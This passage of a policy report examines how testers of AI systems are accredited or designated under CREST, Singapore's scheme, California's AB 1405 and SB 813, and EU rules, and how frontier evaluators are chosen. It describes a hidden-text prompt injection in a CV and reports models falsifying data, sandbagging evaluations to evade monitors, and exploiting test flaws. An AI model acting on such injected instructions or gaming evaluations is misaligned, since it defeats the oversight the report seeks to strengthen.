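| Vulcan | An internal chatbot in Thai, English and mixtures of the two; a retail customer service chatbot |

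Resaro had also tested Singapore Airlines' search assistant with IMDA. According to Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, the aim was to give future testers a method for similar applications, which retrieve documents and write answers from them. Resaro's record therefore suggests a scope of "applications that answer questions from a set of documents", and Vulcan's suggests one that includes Thai. Knovel has worked with text, voice and agents, but its work on one voicebot that had to understand medical students is weak evidence that it could test another, particularly one that has to understand angry customers.

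The foundation presumably saw reports from these projects, which would be better evidence than an application form. But a report shows only the faults the tester found, so the foundation would have to know about the other faults to judge how many the tester missed.

It is also hard to say how demanding the assessment is. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) quotes the foundation's promise of a "meaningful and practical bar". In May, the foundation named six organisations that had shown interest, and five of them were in the first group in October. The sixth, Asenion, had tested a hiring agent in the sandbox. It might have failed, be waiting for a decision, or never have applied.

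### CREST's accreditation for firms that test AI

CREST is best known for accrediting firms for penetration testing, in which a client pays a firm to try to break into the client's systems and report how it got in. CREST launched its Security Testing of AI standard on 25 August 2026. IoT Insider reported that buyers had few ways to distinguish specialists from firms that only claimed expertise. CREST's members had asked for help because clients wanted to know more about the members' credentials in AI testing.

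CREST's standard is for firms that test the security of systems built on generative AI and large language models. CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its practitioners, its methods and its governance, among other things (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* adds quality controls, tools, the process for evaluating risks specific to AI, and the standard of evidence behind the firm's conclusions. It does not mention a minimum level of experience for practitioners or an exam, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 sets a minimum level of experience for auditors of AI management systems.

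The demand for evidence could be important because findings about AI are easy to overstate. Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot revealed its secret instructions. To check this, the client needs the exact prompt, the model version, the settings, and the number of attempts and successes, not just a single screenshot. The tester should also compare the "secret instructions" with the real ones, because the chatbot might have made them up.

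CREST requires a firm to be able to test the model, the application, its prompts, data sources, retrieval mechanisms, memory, tools and plugins, the software that coordinates them, and any downstream systems that the outputs affect. This breadth makes sense because an attack can pass through several of these components. For example, a job applicant might add white text on a white background to a CV, instructing the recruiter's AI assistant to email the shortlist to an outside address. The assistant retrieves the CV, the model follows the hidden instruction, and the email tool sends the list. Testing only the email tool would show that it works as designed, while testing only the model might show that it sometimes follows hidden instructions, but not that this can leak a shortlist.

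Such a broad definition gives little information about what a particular firm is good at. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST before the launch, called the requirements "technology-agnostic". A firm that has tested only document-search chatbots might therefore get the same accreditation as one that regularly tests groups of agents. CREST could avoid this by listing the kinds of system on which each firm has proved its competence.

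No firm appears to hold the accreditation yet. Sentrium Security, a British company, said at the launch that it intended to apply.

### CREST's accreditation for firms that use AI

CREST has a separate accreditation, called AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, for firms that use AI in their ordinary security work. It opened on 28 July 2026 as an optional addition to the existing penetration-testing accreditation, according to *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026). Simpson describes two sets of requirements. Domain 7 covers a firm's governance and oversight of AI in general, and Annex B covers its use of AI in penetration tests.

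In September, CREST accredited the first ten firms: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass (Poireault (2026), in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). Their accreditation shows that they supervise their own AI tools responsibly, for instance when a tool scans a client's ordinary website for weaknesses, but not that they can test a client's chatbot.

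Buyers could easily confuse the July accreditation with the August standard. One CREST member, welcoming the standard, said it would help build trust in "the wider use of AI-enabled cybersecurity services", a phrase that better describes the July accreditation. A firm could also truthfully advertise "CREST AI accreditation" without saying which one it has.

CREST announced the ten firms 37 days after applications opened. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, had told Poireault that the accreditation would be less meaningful if members had to wait a few more months. That speed is understandable when firms are adding to an accreditation they already hold. But if CREST assesses applicants against the August standard as quickly, it will have little time to watch each one test an AI system.

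### How the two scopes differ

AI TAP defines competence by the type of application, the list of risks and the testing services that a firm offers. CREST defines it by the technology and by one discipline, security. The difference shows up in the faults that each kind of accredited firm should be able to find. For a hospital chatbot that can also book appointments, the two scopes would probably compare like this:

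| Question for the tester | AI TAP, using the original Starter Kit | CREST's Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does it invent doses? | Yes | Only if an attacker can cause it |
| Does it insult patients? | Yes | Only if an attacker can cause it |
| Can a user get another patient's results? | Yes | Yes |
| Can an attacker use it to get into an outside company's booking system? | Probably not, because of the exclusion for third-party systems | Yes |
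| Could the underlying model help someone make a weapon? | No | No |

A hospital worried about wrong doses and stolen records would need both kinds of competence. If it hired a firm with only the CREST accreditation, the report might contain no serious findings because nobody had checked for medical errors.

Neither accreditation would help a developer find out whether its new coding agent could break into other people's networks. A CREST-accredited firm tests whether attackers can break into an AI system. The same staff might also be good at testing whether the agent can carry out attacks, but they would have to elicit its full ability, which is a different skill from finding holes in its defences.

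Physical machines also need a different kind of tester. ST Engineering, a Singaporean technology company, plans to open a centre in 2027 to check the software in humanoid robots, drones and robotaxis for hidden weaknesses.

### Whether anyone watches the testers work

Neither scheme's published description mentions a witnessed assessment or a test with planted faults. The AI Verify Foundation calls rigorous documentation "central" to its process and expects clear evidence of a firm's findings. DNV's *We are CREST accredited* says that CREST's audit for ordinary penetration testing examines a firm's operating procedures, testing approaches and security measures. Both schemes may do more in practice, but customers can't assume it.

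Documents can show that a firm has a sensible method and records its work properly, but they are much worse at showing whether it finds the problems in a system. A lazy tester who tries 20 obvious prompts and a skilled one who correctly concludes that the system is secure can both write a well-organised report with no findings.

Planting faults would be fairly easy for this kind of testing. The organiser could build a customer service chatbot with an out-of-date price list, a document containing a hidden instruction, a memory that sometimes mixes up two customers, and a refund tool that doesn't check who is asking. Each applicant would have a week to test it. Because the organiser would know every planted fault, it could count how many the applicant found and how many of the applicant's other findings were false alarms. The planted faults would be realistic, since developers often make mistakes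 like these.

The exercise would need enough faults to be fair. Suppose a good firm has a 90% chance of finding each fault, a mediocre firm has a 60% chance, and the pass mark is 80%. If the organiser plants ten faults and the chances are independent, the mediocre firm passes about 17% of the time and the good firm fails about 7% of the time. With 20 faults, these error rates fall to about 5% and 4%. The organiser would also have to change the faults each round, because applicants talk to one another.

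### Whether penetration testing is a good basis for testing AI

Applicants for CREST's Security Testing of AI accreditation must already hold its penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. CREST evidently assumes that firms need conventional security skills to test AI. AI TAP has no such requirement, although the Starter Kit includes adversarial prompts among its risks.

CREST's assumption has considerable merit, because many serious faults in AI applications are ordinary security faults. If the database behind a hospital's chatbot returns any record to anyone who supplies a patient number, a penetration tester might discover this in minutes, while a machine learning specialist could spend days trying to trick the chatbot into revealing the same record. Penetration testers are also used to working on live systems without damaging them, getting permission for each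 attack, and keeping their findings confidential.

On the other hand, Compare the Cloud points out that conventional testers may never have encountered attacks such as prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads. These attacks are also less reliable than most ordinary ones. A flaw in a login page can usually be exploited every time, but a malicious prompt might work in only 3% of attempts. A tester used to login pages may try the prompt only once, and will then probably conclude that the system is safe. The tester would need 99 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and at least as many again to check that a fix has worked.

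CREST evidently doesn't consider competence in penetration testing sufficient, since it created a second accreditation. Whether that competence is necessary depends on the job. A team that has to test everything in CREST's broad definition needs someone who understands networks and access controls. But the penetration-testing requirement applies to the firm, so a group of excellent prompt-injection researchers would have to build their own penetration-testing service or join a company that has one. A firm can also apply for both accreditations together, so CREST doesn't insist on a long record in conventional testing, which makes the requirement weaker evidence of experience.

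The requirement would make much less sense for AI TAP. Knowing how to break into a server doesn't help much in judging whether a legal research tool has cited the right case, or whether a chatbot has replied appropriately to a distressed teenager. A regulator that applied CREST's rule to AI testing in general would exclude many of the people best able to find such faults.

Experience from other fields is only indirect evidence of how well security skills transfer to AI. CREST could test its assumption by giving the same faulty chatbot to its conventional penetration testers, AI specialists with no security background, and mixed teams. If the conventional testers found few of the faults that involve the model, CREST would have good reason to require more AI experience from individual practitioners. If the AI specialists did as well as the mixed teams, it would have good reason to drop the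 prerequisite.

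## California's laws on AI auditors and the wider American debate

California has put its rules on AI evaluators into law, whereas AI TAP and CREST's accreditation are voluntary schemes. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813, under which the state will designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that he also called on the federal government to pass national rules.

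The Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology department, will run both schemes. Under AB 1405, auditors describe their own skills and the agency publishes the descriptions. SB 813 requires the agency to decide whether an applicant has the necessary skills, but the agency has not yet written the criteria. Neither law requires any company to commission an audit.

### What AB 1405 requires

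The agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for complying with state law. For example, another Californian law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing the risks of their models. A firm that checked whether a developer followed its framework would be conducting a covered audit, but a firm that only tested whether the developer's new model could write malware probably would not.

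To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and submits:

- its name and contact details
- a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in up to 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

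An auditor with no accreditation can leave that item blank, and it can redact trade secrets from its operating procedure. The law does not require the agency to check any of this information or to reject applicants who lack skill. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules on competence apply later, when the auditor takes on a job. The people it assigns must together have the necessary skills, "including any specialized expertise necessary for the subject matter and scope". They must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and their report must describe anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess. The agency can adopt further professional standards on competence.

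The rule on team skills is good because it applies to each job separately. If a firm that tests healthcare chatbots sent the same clinicians to audit the security controls on a coding agent, it would break the law. But the agency investigates after someone reports a violation, and the auditor only has to give its report to the company it audited, which is unlikely to complain about a favourable report. The most likely complaint would come from an employee who knew that nobody on the team understood agents, and AB 1405 protects such employees from retaliation.

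The agency may remove an auditor from the register for any violation, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem or contest the removal.

The law treats licensed accountants differently, deeming them to satisfy its rules on reports, independence and team skills if they follow their profession's own standards. If the agency finds a violation, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This approach makes sense for much of the work, because accountants regularly examine internal controls, but less so when the control is itself a technical test that an accountant may be unable to judge, such as a developer's check on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

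### How the types of system disappeared from the register

The first draft of AB 1405, from February 2025, required auditors to list the types of AI systems or models they were "qualified to audit". This list would have been a self-declared scope of competence. In April 2025, a committee amendment replaced "qualified" with "enrolling". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), a staff analysis, says that the amendments would clarify what auditors must submit, but does not explain this change. Under the new wording, a firm that listed image generators would be stating that it intended to audit them, without claiming to be qualified to do so.

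On 25 August 2026, the Senate replaced the types of system with the list of California laws. The laws an auditor lists are a poor guide to its competence. An auditor that lists the law on frontier models, for example, might understand cyberattacks, biological weapons, both or neither.

The same amendment weakened the requirements for the operating procedure. The previous draft required enough detail for a third party to assess whether the audits followed recognised standards. It also required documents to substantiate any claims about accuracy. Under the amended version, an auditor has to refer to the standards it uses and describe the basis for its claims. If it claims that its automatic grader agrees with doctors 95% of the time, it can describe the study that found this without submitting the results.

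However, the August amendment also introduced the rule on team skills, the ban on unregistered auditors and the agency's power to investigate. In effect, legislators removed competence from the register and made it a requirement for each audit. Customers gained some legal protection but lost information that would have helped them choose an auditor. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, had supported the bill because the register would show auditors' experience and qualifications in one place. A company that wants an audit of its voice assistant will instead have to read a series of 500-word descriptions.

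The agency estimated that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. According to CalMatters, the tasks it listed included building the system, managing data and handling complaints. They did not include technical assessments of the auditors.

### What SB 813 requires of an IVO

SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. This deadline does not cover the first designation, which could come later.

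Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the agency needs to verify the application. When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider at least whether the applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment
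- employs or otherwise engages people with "sufficient technical expertise"
- manages conflicts of interest
- is independent of the company it assesses.

The agency has to decide how much expertise is enough. The words "otherwise engages" allow an IVO to rely on contractors. Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 813 does not require the IVO to have someone on staff who can judge the contractors' work.

A bigger problem is that the law does not mention the scope of a designation. It defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of "an AI system or model". A firm that had tested only healthcare chatbots could meet this definition, and nothing in the law would limit its designation to those chatbots.

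The agency could and should add limits when it writes the criteria. The EU's designation codes are a possible model for dividing competence by technology. To divide it by risk, the agency could start from a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. An IVO could hold a designation for one of these areas and not the others.

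The agency will also have to decide what kind of work an IVO does. The law defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits of internal controls. But under another clause, an IVO does not have to audit compliance with state law. Anthropic, which supported both bills, said that auditors check a developer's controls, while IVOs "technically assess advanced AI models themselves". An organisation that only tests models was presumably meant to qualify as an IVO, though it appears not to meet the definition.

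In its procedures for suspending or ending a designation, the agency must consider six kinds of failure:

- not following appropriate standards
- misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest
- poor documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The list does not include outdated methods, and a designation has no expiry date. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report with summaries of its methods and any changes to the information in its application. A firm still testing agents in 2032 with its 2028 tools could truthfully report no changes every year.

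### How the competence rules in SB 813 changed

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records eight amendments, the first of which replaced the whole text with a scheme for AI. These drafts changed the competence rules most:

| Draft | Who would designate | What an applicant would have to show |
|---|---|---|
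| March 2025 | The Attorney General | A plan for dealing with high-impact risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion and model autonomy |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | A plan for dealing with the risks in which the applicant is expert |
| June 2026 | The Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a commission's criteria | Ability to assess safety, reliability and security, and to verify that the level of risk is appropriate |
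| 24 August 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Ability to assess risks and identify suitable metrics and methods, with expert staff |
| 26 August 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | The same, plus proof of qualifications and documents for checking the application |

The January draft came closest to defining a scope of competence. It would have let applicants tailor their plans to one segment of the AI market. The commission could have revoked a designation if a system that the IVO had verified caused material harm "of the type the IVO is designated by the state to verify", which implies that each designation would have named certain types of harm. Designations would have expired after three years, and the commission could also have revoked one if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete.

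The June draft dropped all of these provisions. Instead, the commission would have written standards for evaluators to apply and stated which type of AI system each standard covered. The 24 August amendment removed the commission and its standards too.

An auditor's findings also had less legal effect than under the draft of May 2025, which may partly explain why the rules became looser. Under that draft, a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, so an incompetent certifier could have made it harder for an injured person to win damages. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. Designation could still become more important if a later law required developers to use IVOs.

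### The Business Software Alliance's objection

The strongest criticism of SB 813's competence rules came from a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. In a letter of 25 August, the Business Software Alliance (2026) objected that an applicant would not need any of the following:

- a minimum level of experience in AI assessments
- a record of successful work on comparable jobs
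- accreditation under a recognised framework
- independent validation of its methods.

The bill also lacked meaningful criteria for judging whether an applicant's benchmarks were technically sound. The association warned that designation would lend the state's credibility to organisations of very different quality. It wanted California to build on international accreditation instead.

The letter addressed the draft of 24 August. Two days later, legislators added the proof of qualifications and the documents for checking applications. This only partly met the objection, because a truthful application can still describe a bad method. The final law contains none of the four requirements, and the association still opposed the bill when it passed on 30 August.

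The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, has not answered these points in detail. His office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says the law creates requirements to ensure that IVOs have "appropriate expertise" and "use credible methodologies". This describes what the agency is supposed to achieve but doesn't explain why the legislature set no minimum itself. In an earlier statement to the legislature, McNerney emphasised the need for independent experts who could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". The legislature's analyses list the policy organisation Fathom, which sponsored the bill, as a supporter but quote no reply from it.

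Another supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that a standing body of experts should write and update the technical requirements, because requirements written into a statute could become obsolete before they took effect. It was referring to the commission that legislators later removed, but its argument also applies to an agency that has access to experts.

Some of the association's four requirements are more useful than others. Years of experience are easy to count but are weak evidence of competence. Requiring accreditation would currently favour firms that audit management systems and may never have tested a frontier model.

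Independently validated methods would be the best evidence of competence where they exist. There are none for scheming, so a rule that strictly required them would leave nobody to test for it. The agency could instead require validation wherever possible and have applicants identify any areas where their methods cannot be validated.

The most practical requirement is probably a record of work on the same kind of system and the same kind of risk. This would exclude newcomers, but the agency could let them demonstrate their competence on a system with planted faults.

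The association would probably have opposed a stricter bill too. It considers a state scheme premature and prefers impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves. Its criticism of the competence rules is still largely correct.

The California Chamber of Commerce raised the related question of whether the state could judge expertise at all. It told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that no seven commissioners could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The same doubt now applies to the agency, which has to convene working groups of outside experts, including AI safety specialists and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups can help write the criteria, but it would be unwise to let the engineers decide which firms may evaluate their employers.

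The agency may also find it hard to pay experts to watch applicants at work. The January draft let the commission charge applicants for its costs, but the enacted law has no such provision and appropriates no funds.

### Registration and designation compared

Suppose the healthcare firm has tested one coding agent, badly, and claims in its entry on the AB 1405 register that it is experienced in testing coding agents. The agency publishes the claim. A careful customer can ask to see the earlier report and have an expert read it, but others may take the firm's registration number, which it must display in all its advertising for covered audits, as a mark of quality.

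If the firm makes the same claim in an application to become an IVO, the agency must decide whether to believe it. It could ask for the earlier report, interview the staff who wrote it, or test the firm on a coding agent whose abilities the agency already knows. It could also accept the claim after confirming only that the job took place. SB 813 permits all of these, so the criteria will determine whether designation shows more than registration does.

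If the agency checks only documents, designation under SB 813 could be more misleading than registration under AB 1405. AB 1405 requires the agency to disclaim any endorsement of the auditor. SB 813's disclaimer covers AI systems and models but not IVOs, so customers can reasonably conclude that the state vouches for an IVO's expertise.

A register is cheap and open to newcomers, and former clients and competitors can see an auditor's claims and dispute them. Registered auditors must also keep the documents behind their findings for ten years, so investigators can reconstruct a bad audit long afterwards. But a register works best when customers can judge expertise for themselves, and few companies that need an AI audit can do that.

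### Illinois, Congress and the White House

California set up rules for evaluators without making audits compulsory, while Illinois did the opposite. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires a yearly outside audit of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The audits begin in 2028, a year before California's register has to open.

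The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the Illinois bill before the governor signed it. The bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and their reports must list the people involved, describe the methods and carry the lead auditor's signature. The committee's summary mentions no licence, register or minimum qualification, so developers can apparently choose any third party they consider suitable, and officials can judge the auditor's competence only from the finished report. The public will see only a high-level summary of the findings.

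Other states have considered schemes of their own. TechNet, a technology trade association that opposed SB 813, cited a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. It feared that developers would face several incompatible sets of best practices. Evaluators could also face incompatible requirements if each state tested their competence separately.

A federal scheme could avoid this duplication. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the committee's summary, a Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their standards of practice, and suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to engage a licensed IVO twice a year. Like SB 813, the draft lets the licensing body decide what qualifications IVOs need. But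 the centre would also evaluate AI systems itself, so its staff should be better than a general state agency at recognising a bad test.

The White House has relied on commitments from AI developers. An accord of 29 September 2026 calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

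Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company could benefit if customers or regulators demanded formal qualifications. Her criticism is still sound, because a developer worried about what a cyber specialist might find could hire a firm that knows only data protection and still say that an outside evaluator had assessed its controls. Desai also acknowledges that assurance professionals like her, who understand controls and evidence, are not automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system, and neither are technical evaluators, who understand how models behave.

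| Measure | Are outside assessments compulsory? | Who decides whether the evaluator is competent? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | No | Nobody in advance, though the agency can investigate complaints |
| SB 813 | No | The Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois law | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Apparently the developer that hires the auditor |
| Federal discussion draft | Yes, twice a year for large frontier developers | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
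| White House accord | Signatories commit to them | Apparently the developer that hires the evaluator |

Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews, which they could do without waiting for legislation. Until they do, or until California designates its first IVOs, a developer that wants to show its evaluator is competent will have to rely on private accreditation or the evaluator's past work.

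## External evaluators of frontier models, chosen by type of risk

No accreditation scheme yet appears to cover tests for dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Developers choose the evaluators themselves, largely by reputation, and tend to use a different one for each type of risk. An EU code of practice sets some conditions for this choice, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had rules for appointing its own evaluators.

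### Who tests what

Developers usually release a frontier model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks that often names outside testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 credits the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, with contributing to a virology test, and reports that METR tested the model's ability to automate AI research. According to Anthropic, METR did similar work on Claude Fable 5.1. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic included results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the model on practice networks.

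OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how Gray Swan, which makes automated red-teaming tools, tested the model's resistance to prompt injection. Apollo Research also tested Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra falsified data much less often than its predecessor, though not all of Apollo's results were improvements.

Each of these organisations answered a fairly narrow question:

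| Organisation | Its work on recent models | What the result would not show |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tested whether Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could automate AI research | Whether they could help someone make a weapon |
| Apollo Research | Tested GPT-6 Astra for deceptive behaviour | How much harm the model could do if it tried |
| Gray Swan | Tested whether planted instructions could hijack GPT-6 Astra | Whether the model would misbehave without an attacker |
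| UK AI Security Institute | Tested Claude Opus 5's hacking ability on practice networks | Whether it would attack a network without instructions to do so |
| Center for AI Safety | Contributed to a virology test for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Whether a novice with the model could complete the laboratory work |

Contributing to a test requires different skills from running one. A virologist can write a hard question about growing viruses without knowing how to get the best answer out of a model. A developer that credits an outside organisation should therefore say whether that organisation contributed to the test or ran it.

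METR concluded, as quoted on the website jc-aiwiki, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This leaves open whether it could complete shorter projects or speed up long ones.

Anthropic described METR's findings on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 as consistent with its own assessment. This agreement is weak evidence of METR's skill, because an evaluator with poor elicitation would also have found that the models couldn't do the work. Evidence of skill is stronger when an evaluator finds something the developer missed, or a reason to doubt its own first result.

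Dividing evaluators by risk also fails when a model might be hiding its abilities. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. If a model did this in a biology test, a biologist might conclude that it knew little about viruses. The biologist would need help from someone who knows how to look for deception, which is Apollo's field.

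### The skills that developers ask for

The Frontier Model Forum, in its August 2025 report, divides outside assessments by purpose as well as by risk. Each purpose requires different skills:

- Confirmation: the assessor checks the developer's own work by repeating tests, reviewing methods or examining the whole argument that a model is safe. Repeating a test requires statistical skill, while examining the argument requires experience of structured safety arguments.
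- Robustness: the assessor applies its own methods or attacks the safeguards. It needs skill in elicitation, red-teaming and threat modelling, which means working out how someone could cause harm. For example, a tester who knows an alternative notation for a chemical might get past a safeguard that recognises only the usual one.
- Supplementation: the assessor provides expertise that the developer lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist's knowledge of which experiments are dangerous.

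A specialist who can help design a biology test may be unable to run one on a new model. According to the Forum, few people combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity. A customer would therefore learn too little about what an evaluator can do from a scope that lists only "biological risks".

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case in which the developer gave outside assessors a task suited to their skills. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it through fine-tuning. Few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise to run the necessary experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the fine-tuning process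 in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

This was probably a sensible choice, but it gave the assessors less chance to find mistakes. The Forum warns that a review of methods can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. The assessors might have noticed signs of a training bug in the records they saw of the model's output, but they didn't repeat the training to check.

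OpenAI's May 2026 playbook sets out what an evaluator has to get right in a test of an agent. Much of it concerns the scaffold, which OpenAI calls the "harness". The right scaffold depends on what the evaluator wants to show:

- To estimate the most that a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably have.
- To compare models, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared scaffold or a standard set chosen in advance.
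- To test safeguards, it should attack them as strongly as the expected attacker could.

A poor choice of scaffold can hide an ability completely. In OpenAI's hacking tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the scaffold condensed earlier parts of a long task and kept the important details available. An evaluator used to short tests might leave this feature out and conclude that the model cannot do long tasks.

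A larger budget can also improve results. In another set of hacking tests, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI wants evaluators to report such a result as a lower bound on the model's ability, and suggests that they also consider the expected cost of each success. If an agent breaks into a system in only 2% of attempts, at $50 an attempt, each success costs $2,500 on average. Many criminals could afford that, so an evaluator that reported only the 2% success rate would make the agent look much safer than it is.

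Evaluators also have to check whether a score reflects the ability being tested. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its first figure for GPT-5.4, based on automatic scoring, was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

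In its test of GPT-5.5, Apollo implied to the model that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it was not deliberately underperforming. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in the comparison samples. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test.

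In both cases, the evaluator reported evidence that made its main result less impressive or less certain. This is a good sign of competence, although OpenAI chose the evaluators and selected the examples.

OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding agent. This should prevent the worst underestimates of a model's capabilities, but it makes the evaluator's skill harder to separate from OpenAI's. A firm that does well with this help might do worse on a model whose developer offers none.

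The playbook leaves open how external evaluators should test for misalignment or other propensities. A developer can check whether an evaluator of hacking capabilities used a strong scaffold and a large budget, but it has much less information to use when choosing an evaluator of scheming.

### Qualified evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Notified bodies have no role in this process. Under the chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

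Besides their own tests, signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test for these risks, subject to two exceptions. An evaluator is qualified if it:

- has significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- has appropriate information security
- has agreed to protect the developer's commercial secrets, if it needs access to them.

It must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.

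The first condition limits competence by risk. An evaluator that qualifies for cyberattacks does not thereby qualify for biological weapons. The chapter also requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk, and suggests three kinds of evidence:

- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- work on a published evaluation method for that risk, if the method is peer-reviewed or widely used
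- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Suppose the firm that tests healthcare chatbots hired two experienced hackers and applied to test a coding agent. The hackers would understand cyberattacks, and the firm's staff would have experience evaluating models. The team could look qualified even though nobody on it had ever tested an agent.

The chapter sets stricter rules for the tests themselves. Evaluations must be internally valid (the result is accurate for the test setting), externally valid (the result is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere) and reproducible. Elicitation must be at least state of the art and minimise the risk that the model deceives the evaluator. It must also match what attackers in the developer's risk scenarios could achieve and the tools ordinary users are likely to have. The developer must provide enough access,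 computing power and time, and the chapter considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

The healthcare firm would break these rules if it gave the coding agent poor tools, but the rules could be enforced only if somebody noticed. Before releasing a model, the developer normally sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains its choice of evaluator and includes any available external reports, as far as confidentiality allows. The developer's report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a broken tool spoiled 20% of the runs, five samples would have a 67% chance of including at least one spoiled run. If it spoiled 5%, the chance would be 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need a reason to suspect a problem and staff who could recognise one.

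The first exception covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met certain conditions, such as completing the full assessment. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the earlier model's, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. This judgement also depends on competent testing, since poor elicitation could make a more dangerous model look no more capable than the earlier one.

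The second exception applies when a developer searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The chapter's example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 business days, about as long as interface had proposed. The developer can then go ahead without an outside evaluation, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

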